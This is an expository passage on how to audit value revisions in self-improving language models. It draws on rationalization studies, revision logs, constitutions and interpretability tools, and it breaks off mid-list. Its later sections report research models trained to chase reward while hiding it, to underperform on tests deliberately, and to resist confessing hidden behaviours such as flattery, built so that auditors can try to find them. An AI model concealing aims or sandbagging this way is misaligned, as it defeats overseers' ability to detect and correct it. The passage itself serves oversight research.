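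When a participant turned over the first page of the survey, a slip of paper with some of the statements on it stuck to the back of the clipboard. This exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the participant's original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to do so. The experimenters asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two they had reversed.

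In total, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, even though suspicions reported afterwards also counted as noticing. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once. Strong opinions protected participants only partly, since 31.4% of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

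These participants were explaining answers they had never given, so their explanations can't have produced the original ratings. The participants may still have had reasons for those ratings, and perhaps weighed them against opposing considerations. Hall and colleagues also see a problem for theories based on gut feelings, because the reversed statements should have felt wrong to anyone with a strong intuition.

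Experts don't seem to rationalize less than other people. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that people rationalize when something that makes a conclusion attractive, but isn't a good reason to believe it, biases their search for justifications. In their example, Dana receives a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, so she tells herself that the newspaper seller is a fool and has sold her wet papers before. In experiments they cite, the order in which cases were presented influenced professional philosophers' verdicts as much as other people's. The philosophers were also at least as likely to endorse general principles afterwards that made those verdicts look reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis acknowledge that the evidence on experts is limited, but they see little sign that expertise helps and suspect that it may supply better material for rationalizing.

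Critics can conclude that the audit holds models to a standard that even moral philosophers fail to meet, and that people who applied that standard to themselves would have to give up many views they are right to hold.

Haidt would not draw that conclusion from his model. He presents it as a description of how people judge, not how they ought to, and as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that reasoning can disrupt automatic judgments, and that a judgment that is automatic now may reflect earlier reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention that Peter Singer's arguments have convinced some people that they should give most of their wealth to charity, a conclusion few of them can have wanted to reach. So people do sometimes change their views for reasons, and an auditor shouldn't dismiss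 a quick judgment without looking at its history.

### Why a training loop needs more scrutiny than a person

Even if people and models were equally prone to rationalization, it could do more damage in a model in a self-improvement loop, partly because the model's errors become material for later rounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Dana later watching a man called Julio keep extra change in a café. She remembers that it was fine for her to keep the $20, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is fine for him too. She reasons honestly this time, but she relies on her earlier rationalization.

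The same could happen to a model. Suppose version B came to forbid the doctor's lie only because of the judge's preference for firm wording. In the next round, the model finds that it still allows a nurse to tell the same lie. It identifies no relevant difference between the two cases, so it forbids both. An auditor who examined only this round would find a resolved inconsistency, and the revision could meet all four conditions. To find the weak point, the auditor would have to trace the nurse verdict back to the doctor verdict, and the doctor verdict back to the judge's preference.

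People also have critics who don't share their biases. In Haidt's model, moral reasoning mostly serves to influence other people, and one person's arguments can change another's intuitions. Two biased lawyers can be useful in a courtroom because somebody else decides the case. In a loop where a model judges its own answers, the model is both lawyer and judge. Adding copies of the model doesn't solve this, since they are likely to share its biases.

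Developers could bring in people or unrelated models as critics, which would make the comparison with human moral life fairer. But critics help only if some of them have a different outlook. Huck's neighbours would mostly have confirmed his belief that he had done wrong. The challenge to their outlook came from abolitionists, who, as Clarke notes, often crossed the river from Illinois to hand out pamphlets in Missouri.

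### What should follow from a failed audit

These differences answer the complaint that the audit is unfair to models, but a failed audit still doesn't refute a moral view. Treating it as a refutation would commit the genetic fallacy, and Huck's case shows that a failure may reflect only the limits of what the auditors can recognise.

Auditing only revisions, and rejecting every one that fails, also favors whatever the model happened to think first. If developers reject version B's view, they keep version A's, though nobody has checked whether version A came to approve of the comforting lie for a good reason or because of some earlier artifact. Developers may have practical grounds for keeping version A in the meantime, such as longer experience of its mistakes, but the failed audit is not itself evidence that version A was right.

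A better response is to treat a failed audit as a reason for review. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of a study by an ice cream manufacturers' group that finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to a person's life. The source gives a reader good reason to search the study for flaws, but it doesn't by itself show that ice cream has no such effect.

For the doctor's lie, the developers could keep version B's new answers out of the next round of training while people outside the loop examine the question. These reviewers would look for independent grounds for the new verdict and test it on hard cases, such as a patient who has asked not to know her prognosis. If the verdict holds up, the developers can keep it, but they should log the grounds as found during the review, not as the cause of the revision. They would then need to test whether the model's view now depends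 on those grounds or only on the habit that the judge rewarded.

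## The case for keeping a written record of every revision

Reviewers who find good grounds for version B's verdict can distinguish those grounds from the model's own reason only if someone has recorded that reason. Waiting until an audit to ask the model for it is risky, because a model may justify a view on request as readily as the people in the park survey did. A revision log preserves the explanation given at the time of the change, before anyone knows how that explanation will be tested.

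### What an entry has to hold

An entry should start with what changed. If the model edited its instructions, the entry should give the old and new wording. If training changed the model's weights, it should give the model's view as measured before and after training. The entry should then give the stated reason and its source, because a reason that the model composed after training can't have guided the training.

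The entry should also record which cases the new view was tested on and who or what approved it, since a panel of doctors is a better approver than a judge model that scores firm wording higher. Finally, the entry should list the findings that would reverse the revision, so that its writer has to give a reason precise enough to be proved wrong.

A complete entry for the doctor example might look like this, with invented figures:

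| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Revision | Version A to version B, through one round of training on the weights |
| Question | May a doctor tell a dying patient a comforting lie about the prognosis? |
| Old view | Yes in 14 of 20 answers |
| New view | Yes in 7 of 20 answers, and in 70 of 200 on a repeat |
| Stated reason | The patient's remaining choices, such as whether to go home and which treatment to stop, depend on knowing the truth |
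| Source of the reason | Version B wrote it after the training round, when a developer asked why its answers had changed |
| Test cases | Patient has hours to live and no decisions left: yes in 76 of 200 answers. A nurse tells the lie instead: yes in 140 of 200 |
| Approval | The judge model scored the training answers. No person has reviewed the revision |
| What would reverse it | Version B objects about as often when the patient has no decisions left |
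| Later revisions that rely on it | None so far |

Version B's objection should have weakened once the patient had no choices left, but its yes answers rose only from 35% to 38%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The nurse result also fits poorly with the stated reason, which applies just as well to a nurse's lie, yet the model still accepts that lie 70% of the time. The revision meets its own condition for reversal, so the developers should set it aside for review. If the entry had left out the test cases and that condition, the change and its reason would both have looked sensible.

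### Withdrawing a reason

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that keeps this kind of record for another program's beliefs. He called it a truth maintenance system.

Each belief in Doyle's system has one or more justifications. A typical justification has two lists and holds when the system accepts everything on the first and nothing on the second. For the belief that the doctor may not tell the lie, the first list might contain "the patient has choices left" and "those choices depend on knowing the prognosis". The second might contain "the patient has asked not to know". If someone later adds that she has asked not to know, the justification fails, even though the system still accepts everything on the first list. The second list therefore serves the same purpose as the log's row on what would reverse a revision.

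When a justification fails, Doyle's system finds every belief that relied on it and looks for another justification for each. It ignores circular justifications, in which beliefs support only each other. Suppose a model forbids the nurse's lie because it forbids the doctor's, then cites the nurse verdict to justify the doctor verdict. Someone who counted log entries would find a reason for each verdict, but Doyle's system would find that neither has independent support. The system stops accepting any belief that has no justification left, but keeps it on file and can restore it if the facts change back.

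This suggests a retraction test for revision logs:

1. Pick a stated reason and use the log to work out which views rely on it and have no other recorded support.
2. Remove the reason from the model's instructions, or retrain the model without it.
3. Measure those views again, along with some views that shouldn't be affected.
4. Compare the changes with what the log implied.

Suppose the log lists the patient's choices as the only support for the doctor verdict, and the doctor verdict as the only support for the nurse verdict. Removing the patient's choices as a reason should then weaken both verdicts. If both stay as strong as before, something missing from the log is supporting them, possibly a learned habit of flat refusal. If the log instead lists a second reason for the doctor verdict and the verdict still weakens, the second reason supported it less than the log indicated. If the model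 also becomes more willing to excuse broken promises, the log is missing a connection.

Doyle's program would always pass, because it accepts a belief only on the basis of its recorded justifications and drops the belief when the last of them is removed. A language model's log is separate from the process that produces its answers, and nothing guarantees that the log matches that process.

Developers could also pass the test by writing software that deletes a rule from the system prompt whenever someone deletes its reason. The model would probably stop following the rule, but this wouldn't show that the reason had affected its behavior. If someone deletes only the reason, the model may keep following the rule simply because it is still in the prompt. Auditors therefore need to test the rule and the reason separately. Suppose the model rejects the doctor's lie 90% of the time with both in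 the prompt, 90% with only the rule, 40% with only the reason and 30% with neither. Adding the reason makes no difference when the rule is present, so the current version is following the rule, even though the reason may have led an earlier version to write it.

### Text with a complete history

Software can at least guarantee a complete record of changes to a text. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. The paper is about computer security rather than ethics.

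PRECEPT was designed to address coding agents' failure to retain lessons. When the researchers showed three agents a failing security test, the agents fixed the weakness 85.7% of the time. In a later session, the same agents introduced that type of weakness in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. PRECEPT therefore gives each agent a library of written principles, which starts with published security advice and changes in response to the agent's own failures. A principle can specify when it applies, what the code must check and what behaviour the code must still allow. It also lists its published source and the step that last changed it.

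Guo and colleagues don't let a model simply rewrite the library, because a model might drop or reword passages that nobody asked it to touch. The library can change only through a closed set of operations, such as adding a principle, editing one field of it, or merging two principles. They define a revision as a sequence of these operations, o₁ to oₙ, applied in order to a library B:

B₀ = B, Bᵢ = oᵢ(Bᵢ₋₁), revised library = Bₙ

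Each operation changes one named target. It works only if the target exists and, for an edit, still contains the text that the edit replaces. If any operation fails, the whole revision fails.

This definition implies a property called "locality and traceability". A revision changes the library only at the targets its operations name. Since the system records every accepted revision, anyone can trace a principle to its published source and to each revision that altered it.

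Models diagnose the failures and draft revisions but can't approve them. Ordinary software runs the agent with the old and new libraries and compares the test results. A model can veto a revision that passes but can't overturn a failure. An improvement of half a standard error can be enough to pass, and a useless revision would show that much improvement on a single measure about 31% of the time by chance. This is a good reason for a log to keep the measurements as well as the decision.

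PRECEPT also keeps rejected revisions and their test results in a ledger so that it can try them again. Of the 96 revisions accepted in the main runs, 29 needed more than one round of testing. In a shorter run without the ledger, the agent produced working, secure code 40.7% of the time, no better than with the original library. With the ledger, it did so 45.7% of the time, but each figure comes from a single run and a gap of a few points could be chance. With the final libraries from the main runs, the agents repeated an earlier weakness in 11.5% of attempts instead of 26.7%.

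The history of a text is most useful when a lesson turns out to be wrong. One agent learned a principle about filling in templates from tasks on leaks of sensitive information. It then applied the principle to web pages that used a different kind of template, and printed "Hello, {Alice}!" instead of "Hello, Alice!". Attempts in which the agent opened this principle failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for other attempts. A model could similarly overextend a moral lesson by applying what it learned about dying patients to patients with a minor illness. A traceable history would help an auditor find the lesson responsible.

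The system's record carries over to ethics more easily than its method of approval, which depends on security tests with a clear pass or fail. A complete history also doesn't prove that the model used the text. Guo and colleagues looked at 30 tasks from larger software projects on which the agent had written working but insecure code. On 10 of them, the agent had never opened any of the library's documents.

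### Sources and losing positions

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) make similar demands of documents about values. They want countries that build their own language models to draft and revise the models' constitutions with public participation, and they use Denmark as their example. Their proposal rules out silent edits and requires every statement to be traceable to the knowledge, assumption or reference that justifies it. Critics can then challenge that source instead of just objecting to the statement.

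People may still disagree with a provision whose source is stated, so Beltoft and colleagues mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. "Underdetermined" means that the document deliberately leaves the matter open. A provision is contested if disagreement persists after informed discussion, follows group lines, and concerns values rather than facts. For contested provisions, the document includes the losing version alongside the main one and notes who proposed it and why. The same committee drafts both, because a separate body might write the minority's text less well.

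The most useful argument for auditors is that a record of only the winners can't show whether one group keeps losing. The same applies to drafts and training answers. An auditor who sees only the winning answers about a doctor's lie will find many respectable arguments. If the log also kept the losing answers, she might notice that they were argued equally well but that more of them contained "it depends".

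Beltoft and colleagues have tested the proposal only in a simulation. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, with half the seats held by developers whom the researchers assumed to be honest. The process worked until more than 55% of the citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. That result depends on assumptions, including that honest committee members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time, and it doesn't show whether recorded justifications help anyone find a mistake.

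The simulation does show that careful approval is slow. Even when every citizen was honest, the committee could process only 20 items per round, and an average of 465 were still waiting at the end. A model could propose revisions much faster than citizens do. Its developers would have to choose which entries people read closely, or the approval row would soon mean very little.

### Asking people whether a change was a gain

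People can also judge a step from one value to another, as in Taylor's account of moral transitions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, drew on that account to develop a method called moral graph elicitation. It has four steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, interviews the participant about what a good answer should consider. If she offers a slogan, it asks about choices in her own life and what she paid attention to when she made them.
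2. GPT-4 turns the interview into a "values card", a title with a short list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. The system merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one card to another. In one of them, somebody who used to rely on discipline realises that the aim was always personal growth and achievement, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully.
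4. Participants read three such stories and vote on whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that type of situation.

The resulting "moral graph" is a map of values whose arrows point towards those that participants consider wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people, who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The three questions concerned abortion, the boy's homework and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their own value's position in the graph, next to one value that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise,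 and 89% thought the position was fair.

An auditor can trace each winning value to the participants who expressed it, and each arrow to a story and a set of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues hope a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows for people to check. In a revision log, such votes would be better approval than a judge model's score.

But GPT-4 made up the stories, following instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The votes therefore show which reasons people accept for a change, but not what caused it. GPT-4 could write a moving story about a doctor who stops lying after a patient dies without having gone home, and a large majority might agree that the doctor became wiser. Version B might still have changed its verdict because the judge favored firm wording.

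Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that more research is needed on how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations. Researchers could also have GPT-4 write a second version of each story with the change reversed. If participants approved of a move from curiosity to discipline as readily as the reverse, the votes would mostly measure GPT-4's skill as a storyteller.

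### What Anthropic's constitution records

The 2026 constitution by Askell and colleagues, which gives reasons for its principles, tells Claude to put human oversight above its other ethical values. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post announcing it, explains that oversight comes first because people need to be able to correct current models, not because it ultimately matters more. These models can behave harmfully because of mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of their situation. This reasoning comes close to stating what would reverse the principle, since it would weaken if developers could reliably check a model's values.

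The published record of revisions is much less detailed. The post gives a general reason for replacing the 2023 list of principles in January 2026, but doesn't identify which of the old principles survived or explain why any particular one changed. It includes a promise to keep an up-to-date version online, but no mention of a list of changes.

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude with the 2026 document, but they have to reconstruct the reasons for the differences. Beltoft and colleagues found that the 2023 principles relied on outside sources, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, whereas the 2026 document relies on its own arguments. They find this troubling because it weakens the link between Claude's values and its users. They also draw a stark contrast between the short, rigid rules of 2023 and the later text. Yuval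 Shany, in an article introduced by the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, presents the later text's preference for broad standards over clear-cut rules as a development of a stance already evident in 2023. A revision record with an entry for each principle could have shown which principles Anthropic meant to change and which it meant to restate.

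Publication dates also don't reliably show which text shaped which model. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. The text wasn't in the model's system prompt, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. Anthropic didn't officially publish the constitution until the following January. A log should therefore link each version of a model to the exact text its developers used to train it.

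### Exact records for text, notes for weights

An auditor can replay the recorded edits to a governing text and arrive at its current wording. If a clause about dying patients looks suspicious, she can find the edit that introduced it and the reason given for it. She could do the same in the loop where Stroganov's models committed prompts with a message about each change.

Developers can also save the weights before and after a round, along with the training texts, the judge's scores and the random choices, and may be able to repeat the run. But the change in the weights doesn't show which argument, if any, produced it. The reason in the log entry is a hypothesis that somebody attached to a measured change. Even a model that can recite the reasons in its constitution, as Opus 4.5 apparently could, may not rely on them.

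The retraction test is also harder to run on weights. The auditor has to retrain the model without any mention of the patient's remaining choices. Deleting those passages could also remove firm wording, medical detail or whole answers. Replacing each passage with a different one of similar length and tone would give a fairer comparison.

Developers can make the notes more precise by measuring more often. If they ask the doctor question after every hundred updates instead of after every round, they can narrow the change down to a smaller batch of training texts. They would still have to work out which texts in that batch caused the change, and whether the arguments in them contributed to it.

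## The case for looking inside the model instead of asking it

Auditors have reason to look inside the model because its weights produce its answers, regardless of what is written in its log. The training texts and the judge's scores produced those weights. If a preference for firm wording caused version B's revision, it should have left traces in the weights or in the training data.

An auditor needs both the weights and the training data. The weights can show what version B's view depends on now, but two different training histories could end in very similar weights, so only the data can show what started the change.

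When a model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment and passes them to the next layer. Interpretability researchers study activations and weights to find out what produces a model's behaviour. They often have only one model to examine, but an auditor of revisions can compare the model before and after the change.

### Comparing two versions

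Model diffing looks for differences between two models without requiring anyone to guess them in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares it to version control, which shows programmers the lines of a program that have changed so they don't have to reread all of it. Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise during training that it was being tested.

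One tool for this is a crosscoder, a kind of dictionary that two versions share. Researchers run both versions on the same texts, then train the crosscoder to rebuild each pair of activations from a small number of entries, called features:

version A's activation ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + f₃a₃ + …

version B's activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

Each strength f is the same for both versions, and most are zero for any given text. The directions a₁ and b₁ represent feature 1 in versions A and B. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strong. If a₁ is close to zero and b₁ isn't, B has acquired a feature that A lacked, perhaps one that is strong on texts about patients making decisions.

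Ordinary crosscoders struggle when training has changed only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore prioritised directions that differ between the versions before and after training. Across 10 models with implanted changes, such as false beliefs, its crosscoder isolated features that caused the new behaviour. It beat other dictionary methods but only matched methods that use no dictionary.

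Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a much simpler comparison. They studied finetuning, which means further training of an existing model, often on a narrow subject. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original and the finetuned model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five word fragments.
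2. Subtract the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate the average difference into words by inserting it into a simple prompt and seeing which words the model predicts.
4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

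One model had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference, it started writing about a cake baking method.

To measure how informative the differences are, researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the finetuning. With the differences and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 finetuned models. The best agent without the differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The relative gap was larger for details, with high grades on 30% of models with the differences and 1% without them.

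These results probably overstate what an auditor could learn about a round of self-training. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to training texts on a single subject. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. When they mixed the narrow texts with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the broad topic. A self-improvement loop that trains on thousands of subjects at once is closer to the mixed case than to the cake case. Even if words such as "patient" and "truth" did appear in the comparison of versions A and B, they would fit either explanation of the revision.

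### Directions that stand for traits

An auditor who already suspects firm wording can look for it directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a suitable method in 2025 under the name "persona vectors", and *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their recipe. The researchers write instructions that encourage a trait and others that encourage its opposite, and have the model answer 20 questions under each. They discard answers that a judge finds incoherent or a poor example of the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

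v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

The vector can help auditors predict how a dataset will change a model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two sets of health answers, one written in the voice of an evil character and the other simply incorrect. Finetuning on the evil character's answers moved the model's activations much further along the "evil" vector, and the resulting model also showed more of the trait.

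In the doctor example, auditors could extract a firmness vector from version A using questions about cooking, so that the vector carries no moral content, and check whether the winning answers lie further along it than the losing ones. They could also track the model during training, as *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does with seven vectors fixed in advance. If version B became firmer on every subject before it turned against the lie, the judge's bias would be a more plausible cause. This wouldn't be proof, since a model with a good reason might also answer more firmly.

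Some of the shift inside a finetuned model may have nothing to do with any trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined 24 finetuned models, nearly all trained to show different traits. About half the length of each model's shift lay along a single direction that all of them shared, which seems to reflect finetuning itself. After the researchers removed this direction, the shifts for traits that oppose each other in behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, pointed no further apart than those for random pairs. Auditors would need a comparison model trained on something irrelevant to know how much shift to expect from finetuning alone.

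It also matters when researchers choose a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that gave harmful or hostile answers 17% of the time after finetuning. Removing one direction from its activations at every layer cut this to 0.25%, which is strong evidence that the behaviour depended on that direction. But the researchers had built the direction by comparing the misbehaving model with its original, so it was almost certain to capture some of the difference. Removing the same direction from the weight update reduced the rate only to 13%. A firmness vector fixed before training is a fairer test, because nobody could have fitted it to the result.

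### What is active when a model answers a moral question

Research so far has mostly concerned implanted facts and personality traits, but Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied moral questions in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They gave a small open model 54 prompts, including 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which one person dies if someone acts and five die otherwise. A platform called Transluce listed the neurons that were unusually active on each prompt, with an automatically written description of each neuron. The researchers counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word such as "harm", "duty" or "fairness".

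About 5% of the listed neurons qualified as ethical, whatever the type of prompt, but their ranking varied. The first ethical neuron typically came third in the list for trolley problems and ninth for other prompts. It came 78th when the prompt asked the model to rank several moral foundations, even though that prompt was full of moral vocabulary. When neurons were grouped by related descriptions, the largest groups for the standard trolley problem concerned medicine and science, trains, and mathematics. A group about sports was among the ten largest for 8 of 17 prompts (classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics), although those 8 had no athletic content.

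Dasdan and colleagues argue that this isn't evidence that the model hardly thinks about ethics. Medical knowledge can be part of a good judgment about a medical dilemma, and a neuron can carry morally relevant information without a moral label. They call the study exploratory. It covers one model with one response per prompt in each collection, depends on a word list, and pools activity from reading the question with activity from writing the answer. Above all, the researchers didn't change any neurons to see whether the verdict changed. They cite other work that did, including a study by Yu and colleagues in which steering a model along directions linked to moral foundations changed its outputs.

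Anthropic researchers have developed a way to read and alter concepts that a model hasn't yet put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their tool the Jacobian lens. They make a tiny change to the activations at one layer, calculate how it would alter the activations at the final layer, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, which they use to score every word in the model's vocabulary:

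word scores = W × normalised(J × h)

Here h is the activation being read, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores. High-scoring words are those the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

The researchers then tested whether these words affect the model's answers. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered "rugby". In a broader test, they split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of such word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

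Two other results bear more directly on revisions. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens. Finding such words in version B would help an auditor, though a habit of writing firmly needn't involve any concept of reward. Another model was trained to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the directions corresponding to these words undid most of the improvement.

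This is some of the best evidence that concepts a model could cite as reasons can also affect what it does. But the basic lens reads individual word fragments. It could show "choices" and "truth" just before version B's verdict, but not the claim that choices depend on truth. The flawed reason about choices the patient has already made might well produce the same two words.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

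A description in whole sentences would be more useful than a list of words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to provide such descriptions in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. This still involves asking the model, but unlike with an ordinary self-report, the researchers know the correct answers during training.

Researchers made 4,760 modified copies of a model. Each copy had a hidden favourite topic, which it brought up only if a message began with a secret code. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any copy, to make the copies correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They used 4,660 copies for training and tested the adapter on the remaining 100.

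On a scale from 1 to 5, the adapter's answers for one model averaged 4.76. Asking the modified copies directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. A second adapter, trained on copies that had read invented news stories, summarised the stories in a headline and scored 4.22.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news stories, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret codes instead of the topics, it failed on all 100 test copies, for each of five models. They suspect that working out which input triggers a behaviour is harder than producing the behaviour.

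To explain moral revisions, an adapter would therefore need training on revisions whose causes are already known. Otherwise, it might learn to produce reasons that sound right, which version B can already do.

### Tracing a verdict back to training texts

Influence functions start from the data. They estimate how a measurement on the trained model would change if one training text had counted for more or less. For the doctor example, a suitable measurement is the log-odds of the verdict "not permissible":

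f(θ) = log [P(not permissible) ÷ P(permissible)]

P is the probability of each verdict for a model with weights θ. Version A gave the verdict "not permissible" 30% of the time, so its log-odds were log(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −0.85. Version B's 65% gives 0.62, a rise of 1.47. The estimated contribution of a single training text z is:

I(z) = −(1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

- θ̂ stands for version B's weights, and n is the number of training texts.
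- ℓ(z, θ̂) is the loss on text z, which measures how badly version B predicts it.
- ∇ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the text, and ∇f is the gradient of the log-odds.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves around θ̂. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one text into the distance that the weights would move, given the pull of all the other texts.
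- The raised T means that the two sides are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

A positive I(z) means the text raised the log-odds. Suppose the estimates for the texts that mention the patient's remaining choices add up to 0.35, and those for firmly worded answers on unrelated subjects add up to 0.95. If the sums are right, removing the first group would lower version B's rate from 65% to about 57%, and removing the second would lower it to about 42%. The auditors would conclude that both mattered but firm wording mattered more.

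The formula can also estimate the effect of replacing a text z with an altered version z′, which is I(z′) − I(z). This estimate takes little compute, and it previews the dependence test if z′ leaves out the patient's choices, or the quality test if z′ contains the flawed argument instead.

Such previews need checking. A language model has too many weights to calculate H exactly, so researchers approximate it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also corrects for the size of each text's gradient so that a few texts with large gradients don't dominate the results. The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which language models don't have. It also assumes a fixed set of texts, but in a self-improvement loop, removing an early answer would change the model's later answers.

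*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), high-scoring texts are relevant on average but don't always have the property researchers were looking for. A text could score highly for the doctor question because it is about hospitals, even if it contains no argument about lying.

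*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares the activations for different answers to the same prompt, without using gradients. This suits preference training, which also uses pairs of answers. The researchers applied the method to a harmful behaviour that emerged from an ordinary preference dataset, and checked the results by changing the data and retraining. Auditors could use any of these methods to choose which texts to test by retraining the model without them.

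### When a cause is also a reason

Suppose retraining confirms that one group of answers caused much of version B's revision. A typical answer in the group reads "No. Her remaining choices depend on knowing the truth." The auditors still don't know what the model learned from these answers. It may have learned that a lie would take decisions away from the patient, or it may only have learned to answer with a flat "No".

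If auditors suppress a feature for patients' choices and version B goes back to accepting the lie, version B's verdict depends on that feature. But the feature may respond to any mention of choices, including those the patient made last year. Even after inspecting the activations more closely, auditors still need the quality test to find out whether the merit of the argument matters.

The methods do make that test more practical. Nobody could write flawed versions of every text in a round of training, but auditors could do it for the few hundred that seem most influential and then retrain the model on the altered texts.

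### Games in which auditors look for a known answer

Explanations of a real model's behavior are hard to trust because no one knows the true one. Auditing games solve this problem by having researchers build a hidden behavior into a model for others to find. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward scores and conceal this aim, then asked four teams who didn't know about it to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the aim. Goel and colleagues note that the rules denied the teams the original model, which would have been an obvious aid. In a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

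People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

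The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined or altered activations did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on similar models that had learned from example conversations, and they slightly reduced the agent's success on models with stronger training against confessing.

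This is a serious objection to the view that auditors should look inside. The agent was partly at fault, because it often had the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. In other cases the tool's output was misleading. For example, when the agent steered models towards honesty, they often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Minder and colleagues' agent reached 91%, partly because it could compare two versions of a model, as an auditor of revisions can. None of the tools in *AuditBench* does that. But their models also had unusually narrow training, so the advantage of comparing versions is probably smaller than the gap between these results.

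### A game about the cause of a moral revision

These games test whether auditors can discover what a model does. In the doctor example, everybody knows what version B does and the question is why its verdict changed. A game could test this by producing the same revision in different ways:

1. The builders start with many copies of version A and a large pool of candidate answers to the doctor question. In this pool, the answers against the lie are both firmer and better argued than the answers for it.
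2. They train every copy with the same algorithm but use two judges. One scores only the quality of the argument, after software has evened out the wording. The other only counts hedges such as "it depends".
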